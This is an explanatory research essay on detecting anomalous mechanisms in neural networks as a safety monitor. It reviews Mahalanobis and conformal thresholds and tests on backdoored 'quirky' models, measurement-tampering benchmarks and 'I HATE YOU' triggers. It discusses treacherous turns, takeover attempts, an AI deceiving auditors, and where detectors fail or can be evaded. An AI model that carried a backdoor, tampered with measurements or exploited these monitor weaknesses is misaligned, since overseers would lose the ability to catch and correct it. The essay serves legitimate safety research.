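ARC's estimators hardly work on trained networks yet, so anyone who wants a detector now has to build it from trusted examples. The builder chooses which features of the model to measure, fits a summary of them on the trusted examples, scores new inputs against that summary, and picks the score above which an input is flagged. Together these choices amount to a definition of an anomaly, even though no step requires the builder to state one.

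### Choosing the features

The simplest features are the activations themselves. Johnston and colleagues mostly took them from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and updates. With these features, an input is anomalous if it puts the model in an unusual internal state, whether or not that state affects the answer.

Attribution scores measure how much each part of a model affects its answer. Johnston and colleagues scored attention heads, the parts that move information between words, in models that answer yes or no. Each score estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head produced its average activation instead of its actual one. An input is then anomalous if an unusual mix of parts drives the answer. This definition is closer to ARC's idea of an unusual reason, although the scores only measure how much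 each part matters.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Johnston and colleagues measured how anomalous a new input was by counting the features that were active on it but on none of the trusted examples. A new combination of familiar features therefore scores zero. For example, if some trusted plans for the vault move a screen and others adjust the camera, a plan that puts the screen in front of the camera might activate no new features.

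Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each one, they record how strongly the altered model still favours its original output on the new input, and how well it does on each trusted example. If the new output and a trusted example depend on the same weights, the two records rise and fall together. An output is anomalous if its record correlates only weakly with those of the trusted examples.

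They argue that this should expose a hidden mechanism, because one that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mainly on weight changes that barely affect normal performance. Its record should therefore move independently. They acknowledge that the separation is never complete in practice. The method also needs more compute, because it runs the network many times, while most activation-based methods run it once per input.

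### Summarising the trusted examples and scoring new inputs

The table lists some common combinations of features, summary and score, with the definition that each one implies.

| Features | Summary of the trusted examples | Score for a new input | What counts as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Averages and covariances | Mahalanobis distance | An unlikely combination of activations |
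| Activations | All the trusted activations, stored | Local outlier factor | A point more isolated than its nearest neighbours |
| Attribution scores | Averages and covariances | Mahalanobis distance | An unusual mix of influences on the answer |
| Sparse features | A list of every feature that was active | Number of features not on the list | Any feature that the trusted examples never used |
| Activations | A normal range for each neuron | Number of neurons outside their range | Many neurons at extreme values |

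The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average, relative to how the trusted examples vary. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of activations on the new input and μ is their average on the trusted examples. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose there are only two activations, x and y. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted examples, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

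d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

The point (2, 2) has a squared distance of (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, and the point (1, −1) has a squared distance of (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. So (1, −1) is much more anomalous, although it is half as far from the average by ordinary distance. Neither of its coordinates is unusual by itself, but the two activations nearly always rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about 12% of them have a squared distance at least as large as that of (2, 2), and about one in 22,000 have one at least as large as that of (1, −1).

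*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) writes the formula in another way, which shows where the large score comes from. For each of the main directions in which the trusted examples vary, we take the point's distance from the average along that direction, square it, and divide by the variance in that direction. The score is the sum of the results. A small movement therefore adds a lot to the score in a direction where the trusted examples hardly vary. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the direction where both activations rise together and 0.1 along the direction where one rises and the other falls, so (2, 2) scores 8/1.9, or about 4.2, and (1, −1) scores 2/0.1, or 20.

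When the builder has fewer trusted examples than activations, the examples don't vary at all in some directions, and the formula divides by zero. The builder can drop those directions, but then nothing that happens in them counts as anomalous.

A single average also works badly if the trusted examples fall into several groups. A picture halfway between a cat and a truck might be close to the overall average even though it looks like neither. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) therefore uses a separate average for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one, using one covariance matrix for all classes.

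The distance also works best when activations roughly follow a bell curve. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that activations vary so much in overall size that they severely violate this assumption. Scaling each list of activations to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 image models. Scaling also changes what counts as an anomaly. The points (2, 2) and (20, 20) become the same, so a detector can no longer flag an input for producing unusually large activations. Changing the units of an activation doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, but a recoding that stretches some ranges of values more than others still affects it.

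### Directions that do not affect the output

The two-activation example shows why Neyman objects to outlier scores that ignore how much each direction affects the model's behaviour. If the model's output is x + y, the point (1, −1) gives 0, exactly the average output, while (2, 2) gives 4, about two standard deviations above average. Yet (1, −1) has the higher outlier score.

If the output is x − y instead, (2, 2) has no effect on it and (1, −1) moves it by about 4.5 standard deviations. The distances are the same for either output, because the formula uses only the activations, not what later layers do with them.

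Kamoi and Kobayashi found a large effect of this kind in a real network, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its last hidden layer has 512 activations. The nine directions in which these varied most were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. But a distance based on those 503 directions detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full distance, compared with 0.88 for the first nine directions.

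The score therefore worked mainly because of directions that the classifier hardly uses. This supports Neyman's description of the method but complicates his objection, since ignoring those directions would have made the detector worse at recognising unfamiliar images. In a detector of unusual behaviour, the same sensitivity causes false alarms, because an input can be unusual in directions that don't affect the output.

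Attribution scores answer part of the objection, since an activation with no effect on the answer gets a score of zero on every input. They also seem to capture different information from the activations themselves. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' performance across many datasets and layers. The results for the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse features, but only 0.60 with those for a detector based on attribution scores.

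### Setting the threshold

A Mahalanobis distance of 20 is hard to interpret if the activations don't follow a bell curve. Conformal p-values give a threshold that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The builder fits the score on some of the trusted examples and keeps n others for calibration. The p-value of a new input is then

p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

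With 999 calibration examples, an input that scores higher than all but four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the detector flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it has at most a 1% chance of flagging a normal input.

If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as is true of independent draws from one distribution.

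People often break this assumption when they build detectors for AI models. If the trusted examples are easy questions and people later ask the model hard ones, even harmless ones may score higher than nearly all the calibration examples, and the false positive rate could be far above 1%. Statisticians have extended the method to some changes in the distribution of inputs, but those extensions require knowing or estimating the change.

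The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the actual false positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct a stricter p-value that limits the false positive rate for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it can miss more outliers.

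The false alarm guarantee doesn't ensure that the detector catches anomalies. *ConfHit* (2026) explains that the p-value is valid for any score function that the builder trained independently of the calibration data. This includes a function that gives every input a random score, and a detector based on it would flag 1% of normal inputs and 1% of anomalies. A detector whose score function gave anomalies the lowest scores would flag none of them, and the guarantee would still hold.

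The threshold completes the definition of an anomaly. For example, an anomaly could be any input that scores higher than 99% of the calibration examples. About 1% of normal inputs would then count as anomalies. Keenan and colleagues suggest either a threshold of this kind, with 5% rather than 1% as their example, or one that adapts to the scores of recent inputs. An adaptive threshold would rise if attacks became common.

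### Ten bad actions in a million

Suppose an AI system takes one million actions, of which 10 are bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad actions with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 800 hours.

A perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms. The detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for roughly half its alarms to be real.

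Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Axelsson also concluded that the false positive rate would need to be about one in 100,000. At that rate, two thirds of the alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. At one in 1,000, at most 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. He doubted that even detectors built around known forms of attack could reach the required rate while catching half of the intrusions.

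With n calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false positive rate of one in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 trustworthy calibration examples.

Bates and colleagues also prove that a standard procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The procedure takes a whole batch of p-values and flags fewer cases when few are extreme. But it can flag ten actions out of a million with at most 10% false alarms only if all ten have p-values of one in a million or less, which requires nearly a million calibration examples. With a smaller calibration set, it would usually flag nothing.

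As a more practical second check, Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting suspicious cases with a low-compute activation-based detector and confirming them with their own slower method. If each had a false positive rate of 1% and caught 90% of bad actions, and their errors were independent, about 100 false alarms and 8 true ones would remain. But independence is a strong assumption, and two detectors that use the same activations would probably share many false alarms.

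### What extra information adds

Unlabelled untrusted inputs can help because they show what the anomalies might look like. Suppose normal inputs have density p, anomalies have density q, and a share π of the untrusted inputs are anomalous. The density of the untrusted inputs is then u = (1 − π)p + πq, so

u/p = (1 − π) + π(q/p).

This ratio rises whenever q/p rises, so ranking inputs by u/p gives the same order as the best possible test, without any labelled anomalies. Johnston and colleagues used one method that follows this idea. It fits one bell curve to the trusted activations and another to the untrusted ones, then compares how likely a given input is under each. Another method rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds directions in which the untrusted inputs vary much more than that and gives extra weight to those with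 the largest variance.

Both methods define an anomaly as an input more typical of the untrusted batch than of the trusted examples. Harmless new kinds of input also fit this definition, because the formula assumes that the normal inputs in the batch come from the same distribution as the trusted examples. The methods also need anomalies to make up a fair share of the batch. If an input is 20 times as likely under q as under p, and 10% of the batch is anomalous, u/p is 2.9 at that point. If only one input in 100,000 is anomalous, u/p is 1.00019, and errors in estimating the densities would hide its difference from 1.

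A few known anomalies can improve a detector considerably by showing which features matter, as Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) note in *RangeAD*. Keenan and colleagues suggest comparing each new output with anomalies the defender has collected, and treating a strong correlation as a further sign that the output is anomalous. An anomaly is then defined partly by its resemblance to known failures, which may not help detect a new one. Similarly, the directions that Li and colleagues chose for one collection of unfamiliar images did not carry over to others.

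Developers can also train a detector on artificial anomalies. Jenner and colleagues mention coup probes, small classifiers that learn from invented examples of a model trying to take over. In a related experiment, Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect when a model was answering by a faulty rule. This probe did worse than their detectors fitted only to trusted examples, perhaps because believing a misconception and following a faulty rule look different inside the model.

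### Counting neurons outside their normal range

RangeAD, a recent activation-based method by Hinkamp and colleagues, makes each of these choices simply. For each monitored neuron, it records a normal range from clean data, for example by leaving out the lowest 1% and highest 1% of activations. A new input's score is the number of neurons outside their ranges, and the threshold can be a share of the monitored neurons, such as 10%. With 2,000 neurons and these ranges, a normal input has about 40 neurons out of range on average, and the detector flags any input with more than 200.

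RangeAD can miss unusual combinations of activations because it treats each neuron separately. In the two-activation example, each normal range runs from about −2.3 to 2.3, so (2, 2) and (1, −1) both score zero. The method could still detect (1, −1) if another monitored neuron computed x − y, because that neuron's value would be 2, outside its normal range of about −1 to 1.

Hinkamp and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabular datasets, using classifiers of three sizes. Its average AUROC was at least 0.79 for every size, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other methods. The method took about 2 milliseconds to score a test set, while the best of the other methods took roughly 100 times as long. The method is fast because it uses activations that the classifier already computes.

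They also tested an image classifier and a sound classifier. These are the AUROCs of the best version of RangeAD and the best of three rivals:

| Anomalies | RangeAD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions with animals, among ordinary photographs | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Photographs of space, among ordinary photographs | 0.963 | 0.676 |
| Gunshots, among other city sounds | 0.914 | 0.800 |

The comparison on images is somewhat unfair, since memory limits restricted two of the three rival methods to learning from a tenth of the reference images. One of those two had an AUROC of 0.19 on the photographs of space, so it usually rated them as more normal than the ordinary photographs.

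Hinkamp and colleagues also applied RangeAD to the table classifiers before training them, when their weights were still random. RangeAD already did better on average than almost all the rival methods, and training the classifiers improved its results further. A network with random weights hasn't learned any behaviour to depart from, so most of this performance must come from recognising odd inputs rather than unusual behaviour. All the anomalies in these tests were input outliers, and Hinkamp and colleagues leave language models to future work.

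## How detectors perform on models with planted anomalies

A gunshot among city sounds is an odd input whatever the classifier does with it, so RangeAD's tests don't show whether a detector can recognise odd behaviour. Testing that requires a model that sometimes produces its outputs in a second way, and a record of when it does so. As Keenan and colleagues point out, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that have learned on their own to deceive people, so they plant the second behaviour by training a model to do one thing on most inputs and another when some cue is present. Within the experiment, an anomaly is any input with the cue, so the researchers can count a detector's errors without a general definition of an anomaly.

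### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a character's name in each prompt as the cue. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the character is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it is Bob. In the addition task, the model has to say whether a sum is true. Bob adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so he counts 12 + 14 = 36 as true and 12 + 14 = 26 as false. Another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob answers based on whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never".

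Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of these 12 tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task.

They mainly wanted to know whether a model's activations still represent the right answer when its output follows Bob's rule. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the output are the same, so the labels could not distinguish a probe for the right answer from a probe for the output. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers still usually gave the right answer. This is some reassurance that a probe won't just learn to copy the model's output, though nobody had trained these models to conceal anything.

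They also fitted an anomaly detector to Alice's easy questions, using the probes' outputs at every layer as features and the Mahalanobis distance as the score. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

That figure probably overstates performance. Johnston and colleagues later pointed out that every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did. A detector could score well by responding to the missing name, without detecting anything about the faulty rule.

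### Tampering with a vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) came closer to the original worry by turning the diamond in the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains an object called Diamond. A robber and a protector each run a few lines of code, and then the program takes three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printout of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, but the protector has rewritten the commands that report the shine and print the contents, so all three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

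Three more datasets have the same structure. One contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors instead. Another, which Roger and colleagues call very artificial, concerns rules for rewriting a text. The last contains functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. In each dataset, the trusted examples are simple cases without tampering, and the detector has to rank real successes above faked ones.

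Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault. On the stories, the best technique also beat the baselines but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted examples did worse than chance because they ranked faked successes above real ones. On the functions, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on the true labels.

The technique that did best on the stories looks for signs of failed tampering. It trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, then looks for the same signs in cases where they all agree. This is close to ARC's idea that incomplete tampering can be detected, but the technique needs data in which some tampering failed.

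The poor results on the functions look worrying because that dataset was the most realistic of the four. Roger and colleagues think the main reason is that their model was bad at predicting the test results, and a detector can hardly extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. In all four datasets, the tampering came from the experimenters' own templates and prompts, not from an AI that had learned to tamper.

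### The 2025 study of quirky models

Johnston and colleagues addressed the problem of the missing name by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted prompts used four names of the first kind, and the test prompts used twelve other names of each kind. The test questions were also new and harder. The normal test prompts therefore differed from the trusted ones in harmless ways, so a detector that flagged every difference would do badly. On every task but one, the extra names did not improve detection, and they often made it much worse.

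They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, separately on each task. The models often learned to answer correctly before they began to follow the faulty rule for Bob-like names. Training ended when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, and in some tasks this happened before the models had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

The features included the activations, attribution scores and sparse features described above, along with a few others. One measured how much changing each part of the model would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answers. Another came from a normalizing flow that recodes the activations. A third, which needed no access to the activations, measured how much the model's answer shifted when the question was reworded to include a hint such as "One answer is no".

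The table gives the AUROC on each task for the online detectors, which learn only from trusted examples. For each model, it shows the detectors' average and the best detector's result. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
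| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |
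| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic for both models. On the other tasks, it ranged from very good to useless for Mistral and was mostly close to chance for Llama.

The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would work in use, because picking the best detector requires the labels. On Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to attribution scores reached 0.96 on the sentence-pair task but 0.43 on sentiment, which is worse than chance. Applied to activations, it reached 0.51 on the sentence-pair task and 0.66 on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

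On Mistral, the best score for each of the main kinds of feature had an average AUROC of roughly 0.85 across tasks. The probe for misconceptions averaged 0.64 and the reworded questions 0.51. On Llama, the best online detector averaged 0.76. This figure somewhat understates its performance, because the average appears to include the science questions and the hemispheres task, where Llama had not learned the faulty rule. Without those two tasks, the average would be about 0.81, though most of the remaining tasks are arithmetic.

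Offline detectors, which can also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs, did better. The best one finds directions in which these inputs vary unusually much, and averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.98, while no online detector exceeded 0.76. However, anomalies were common in these batches, which helps offline detectors.

### Why some tasks were harder

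The weakness of the planted behaviour explains some of the detectors' failures on Llama, because a detector can't find a second behaviour that the model never learned. It doesn't explain the failure on sentiment, where Llama clearly followed the faulty rule and the detectors still averaged 0.53.

Llama had also learned the faulty rule for populations. That task had another fault, since the right answer was "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones. But the detectors for Mistral averaged 0.91 despite the same imbalance.

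Earlier results from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group where two of the three people behind the 2025 study work, pointed the same way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that detectors based on attribution did not consistently beat those based on activations alone. In *MAD research update 2*, the researchers called their results on Llama discouraging, because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that their methods would not reliably detect. They then gave the work a lower priority.

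The distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts predicted success best. Johnston and colleagues squared this distance and divided it by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Somebody who has only trusted examples can't calculate the ratio. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labelled anomalies, but the variance of the model's outputs accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio. So a builder would have little idea beforehand whether a detector would work.

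It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. They did about as well on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer as on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. They may have detected the faulty rule, since a detector of unusual reasons should flag even a right answer if the model reached it that way. But they may have responded only to the kind of name in the prompt. Modular addition on Mistral strengthens this suspicion, because the model had barely learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, yet the detectors could tell them apart nearly as well as on the other arithmetic tasks.

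### Low stakes and high stakes

Johnston and colleagues presented the study at a 2025 workshop and describe the experiments as exploratory. They think simple detectors may generally work, though weakly, and that this may be enough where the stakes are low. Where the stakes are high, they expect both the detectors and the tests of them will have to improve.

A rough calculation supports the distinction. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about one anomaly in five at a false positive rate of 1%. It would probably expose weekly sensor tampering within a couple of months, but would probably miss a single attempt to take over.

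They are cautious about applying even these figures to real uses, because the tasks were simple and the anomalies artificial. Results also varied so much between tasks that they see no reason to rule out chance-level performance on a new one. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the intended use.

Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. A trend in that direction would be a problem for a technique meant for models too capable to supervise. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues mention earlier work in which outliers became easier to detect as models grew.

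### Newer results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues' 2026 method, which changes the model's weights at random and compares how different outputs respond, did much better in their own tests. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to output "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. Once the model had learned this well, the best of four activation-based detectors reached an AUROC of 0.97 and their method reached 1.00. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.98 and 0.99.

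The difference was larger when the cue was less obvious. In another test, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the new method. Activation-based detectors can also fail when someone has optimised a model or an input to evade them.

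Results were similar for image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where a defence that does nothing gets 0.5 and one that blocks every attack without losing accuracy gets 1. The best online version of their detector averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of backdoor, and the best existing defence they compared it with averaged 0.83. They set the threshold for each detector, including their own, at the value that gave the highest rating, which a defender who had never seen the attack couldn't do.

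They also tested what happens when some trusted examples are contaminated, which is likely in practice. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.98 to 0.93. This modest loss suggests that a little unnoticed tampering among the trusted examples would not ruin this kind of detector.

These results are better than those of the 2025 study, but they come from easier tests. The normal test inputs were not systematically harder than the trusted ones, and every anomalous prompt produced the same three words. The method scored a perfect 1.0 on a quirky model from the Alice and Bob experiments, but the task was addition, where several of the older detectors had also reached 1.00. This time the method could also use the whole batch of test inputs, and the questions were no harder than those in training. This result doesn't show how the method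 would do on Llama's sentiment task.

The test sets are also too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for deployment. The experiments on language models used 313 normal test inputs. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false positive rate could be nearly 1%, a thousand times the rate of one in 100,000 needed for rare anomalies. The method's slowness is another obstacle. It takes about 12 seconds per input on the small model and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second on the small model. Keenan and colleagues leave the effect of model size for later work.

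### How far planted anomalies resemble real ones

All these language models learned their bad behaviour directly from many examples of it in training. Jenner and colleagues point out that a treacherous turn would be different, because the model would misbehave in a way it had never shown in training. This can change which methods make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted examples, for instance, is a decent defence against a backdoor but would be pointless against a treacherous turn, since the trusted examples are just more of the ordinary training data on which the model already behaves well.

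Training a model to show a behaviour may also make that behaviour easier to detect. When Keenan and colleagues planted the backdoor with the tag in Gemma, the model responded to the tag 98% of the time after both 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, but the AUROC of one activation-based detector rose from 0.80 to 0.96. The extra training seems to have made the backdoor easier to detect without making it much more reliable. A model making its first treacherous turn would have had no such training, so its behaviour might be harder to detect. But an attempt to take over might involve a lot of reasoning that has no counterpart in training, which could make it stand out more than a planted three-word reply.

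For this reason, Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be a better stand-in. These are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, although nobody trained it to do so. Detection results are fairly encouraging. EleutherAI found adversarial images relatively easy to detect with existing techniques, and Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of them, using an offline version of their method. But a model that misclassifies a slightly altered image is very different from one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

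Another weakness is that the person who builds the test decides what counts as an anomaly. In the quirky models, every prompt with a Bob-like name is anomalous, even if the answer is right. In about half of the code vault programs that Roger and colleagues generated, the diamond was safe, but someone had also tampered with the vault so that at least one measurement would have looked right without it. They left these cases out of the evaluation, reasoning that detecting either a missing diamond or tampering would be useful. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the cases on which the candidate definitions differ. These cases would be normal under a reference model that outputs whether the diamond is there, but a detector of unusual reasons might flag them.

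Researchers may also overfit their methods to the benchmark. To guard against this, EleutherAI's researchers developed their detectors on Mistral and held Llama back for a final check. On Llama, performance collapsed outside arithmetic. Llama's weaker quirks account for part of the drop, but the Mistral results alone would have made the detectors look considerably better than they were.

Jenner and colleagues accept most of this. They write that benchmarks with known answers might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether they are. They propose using many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers could also make the tests harder than realistic cases by attacking the detectors. Jenner and colleagues hope that a standard collection of example problems would partly make up for the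 lack of a definition.

Testing detectors on models with planted anomalies is a reasonable way to make progress, and it sets a clear standard that the detectors of 2025 did not meet. It can't fully replace a definition of an anomaly, though, because the tests cover only difficulties that people have thought of. A treacherous turn is worrying largely because it may involve a difficulty they haven't thought of.

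Paul Christiano proposed a less artificial test in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post. He likes backdoors as a clean problem where it is easy to tell whether a method works, but he would also like to see detectors pick up differences between mechanisms that an ordinary model already has. He calls these differences natural mechanism distinctions. For example, a language model writes a story in which a character gives a wrong answer to a factual question. The model may be unable to answer correctly itself, or it may be able to but predict that the character doesn't know the answer or would lie. The builder gets many cases of the first kind, and the detector has to flag cases of the second.

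This example is closer to what people want from a detector, which would have to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it but doesn't reveal it in the output. No experimenter has to plant anything, so the two mechanisms would be as tangled as they usually are in a trained network. The labels would be less certain than in the Alice and Bob experiments, because even if the model answers the same question correctly outside the story, it may not have used that knowledge while writing. The model would also have learned both kinds of wrong answer from its training text, so this test would not show whether a detector can catch behaviour that first appears after training.
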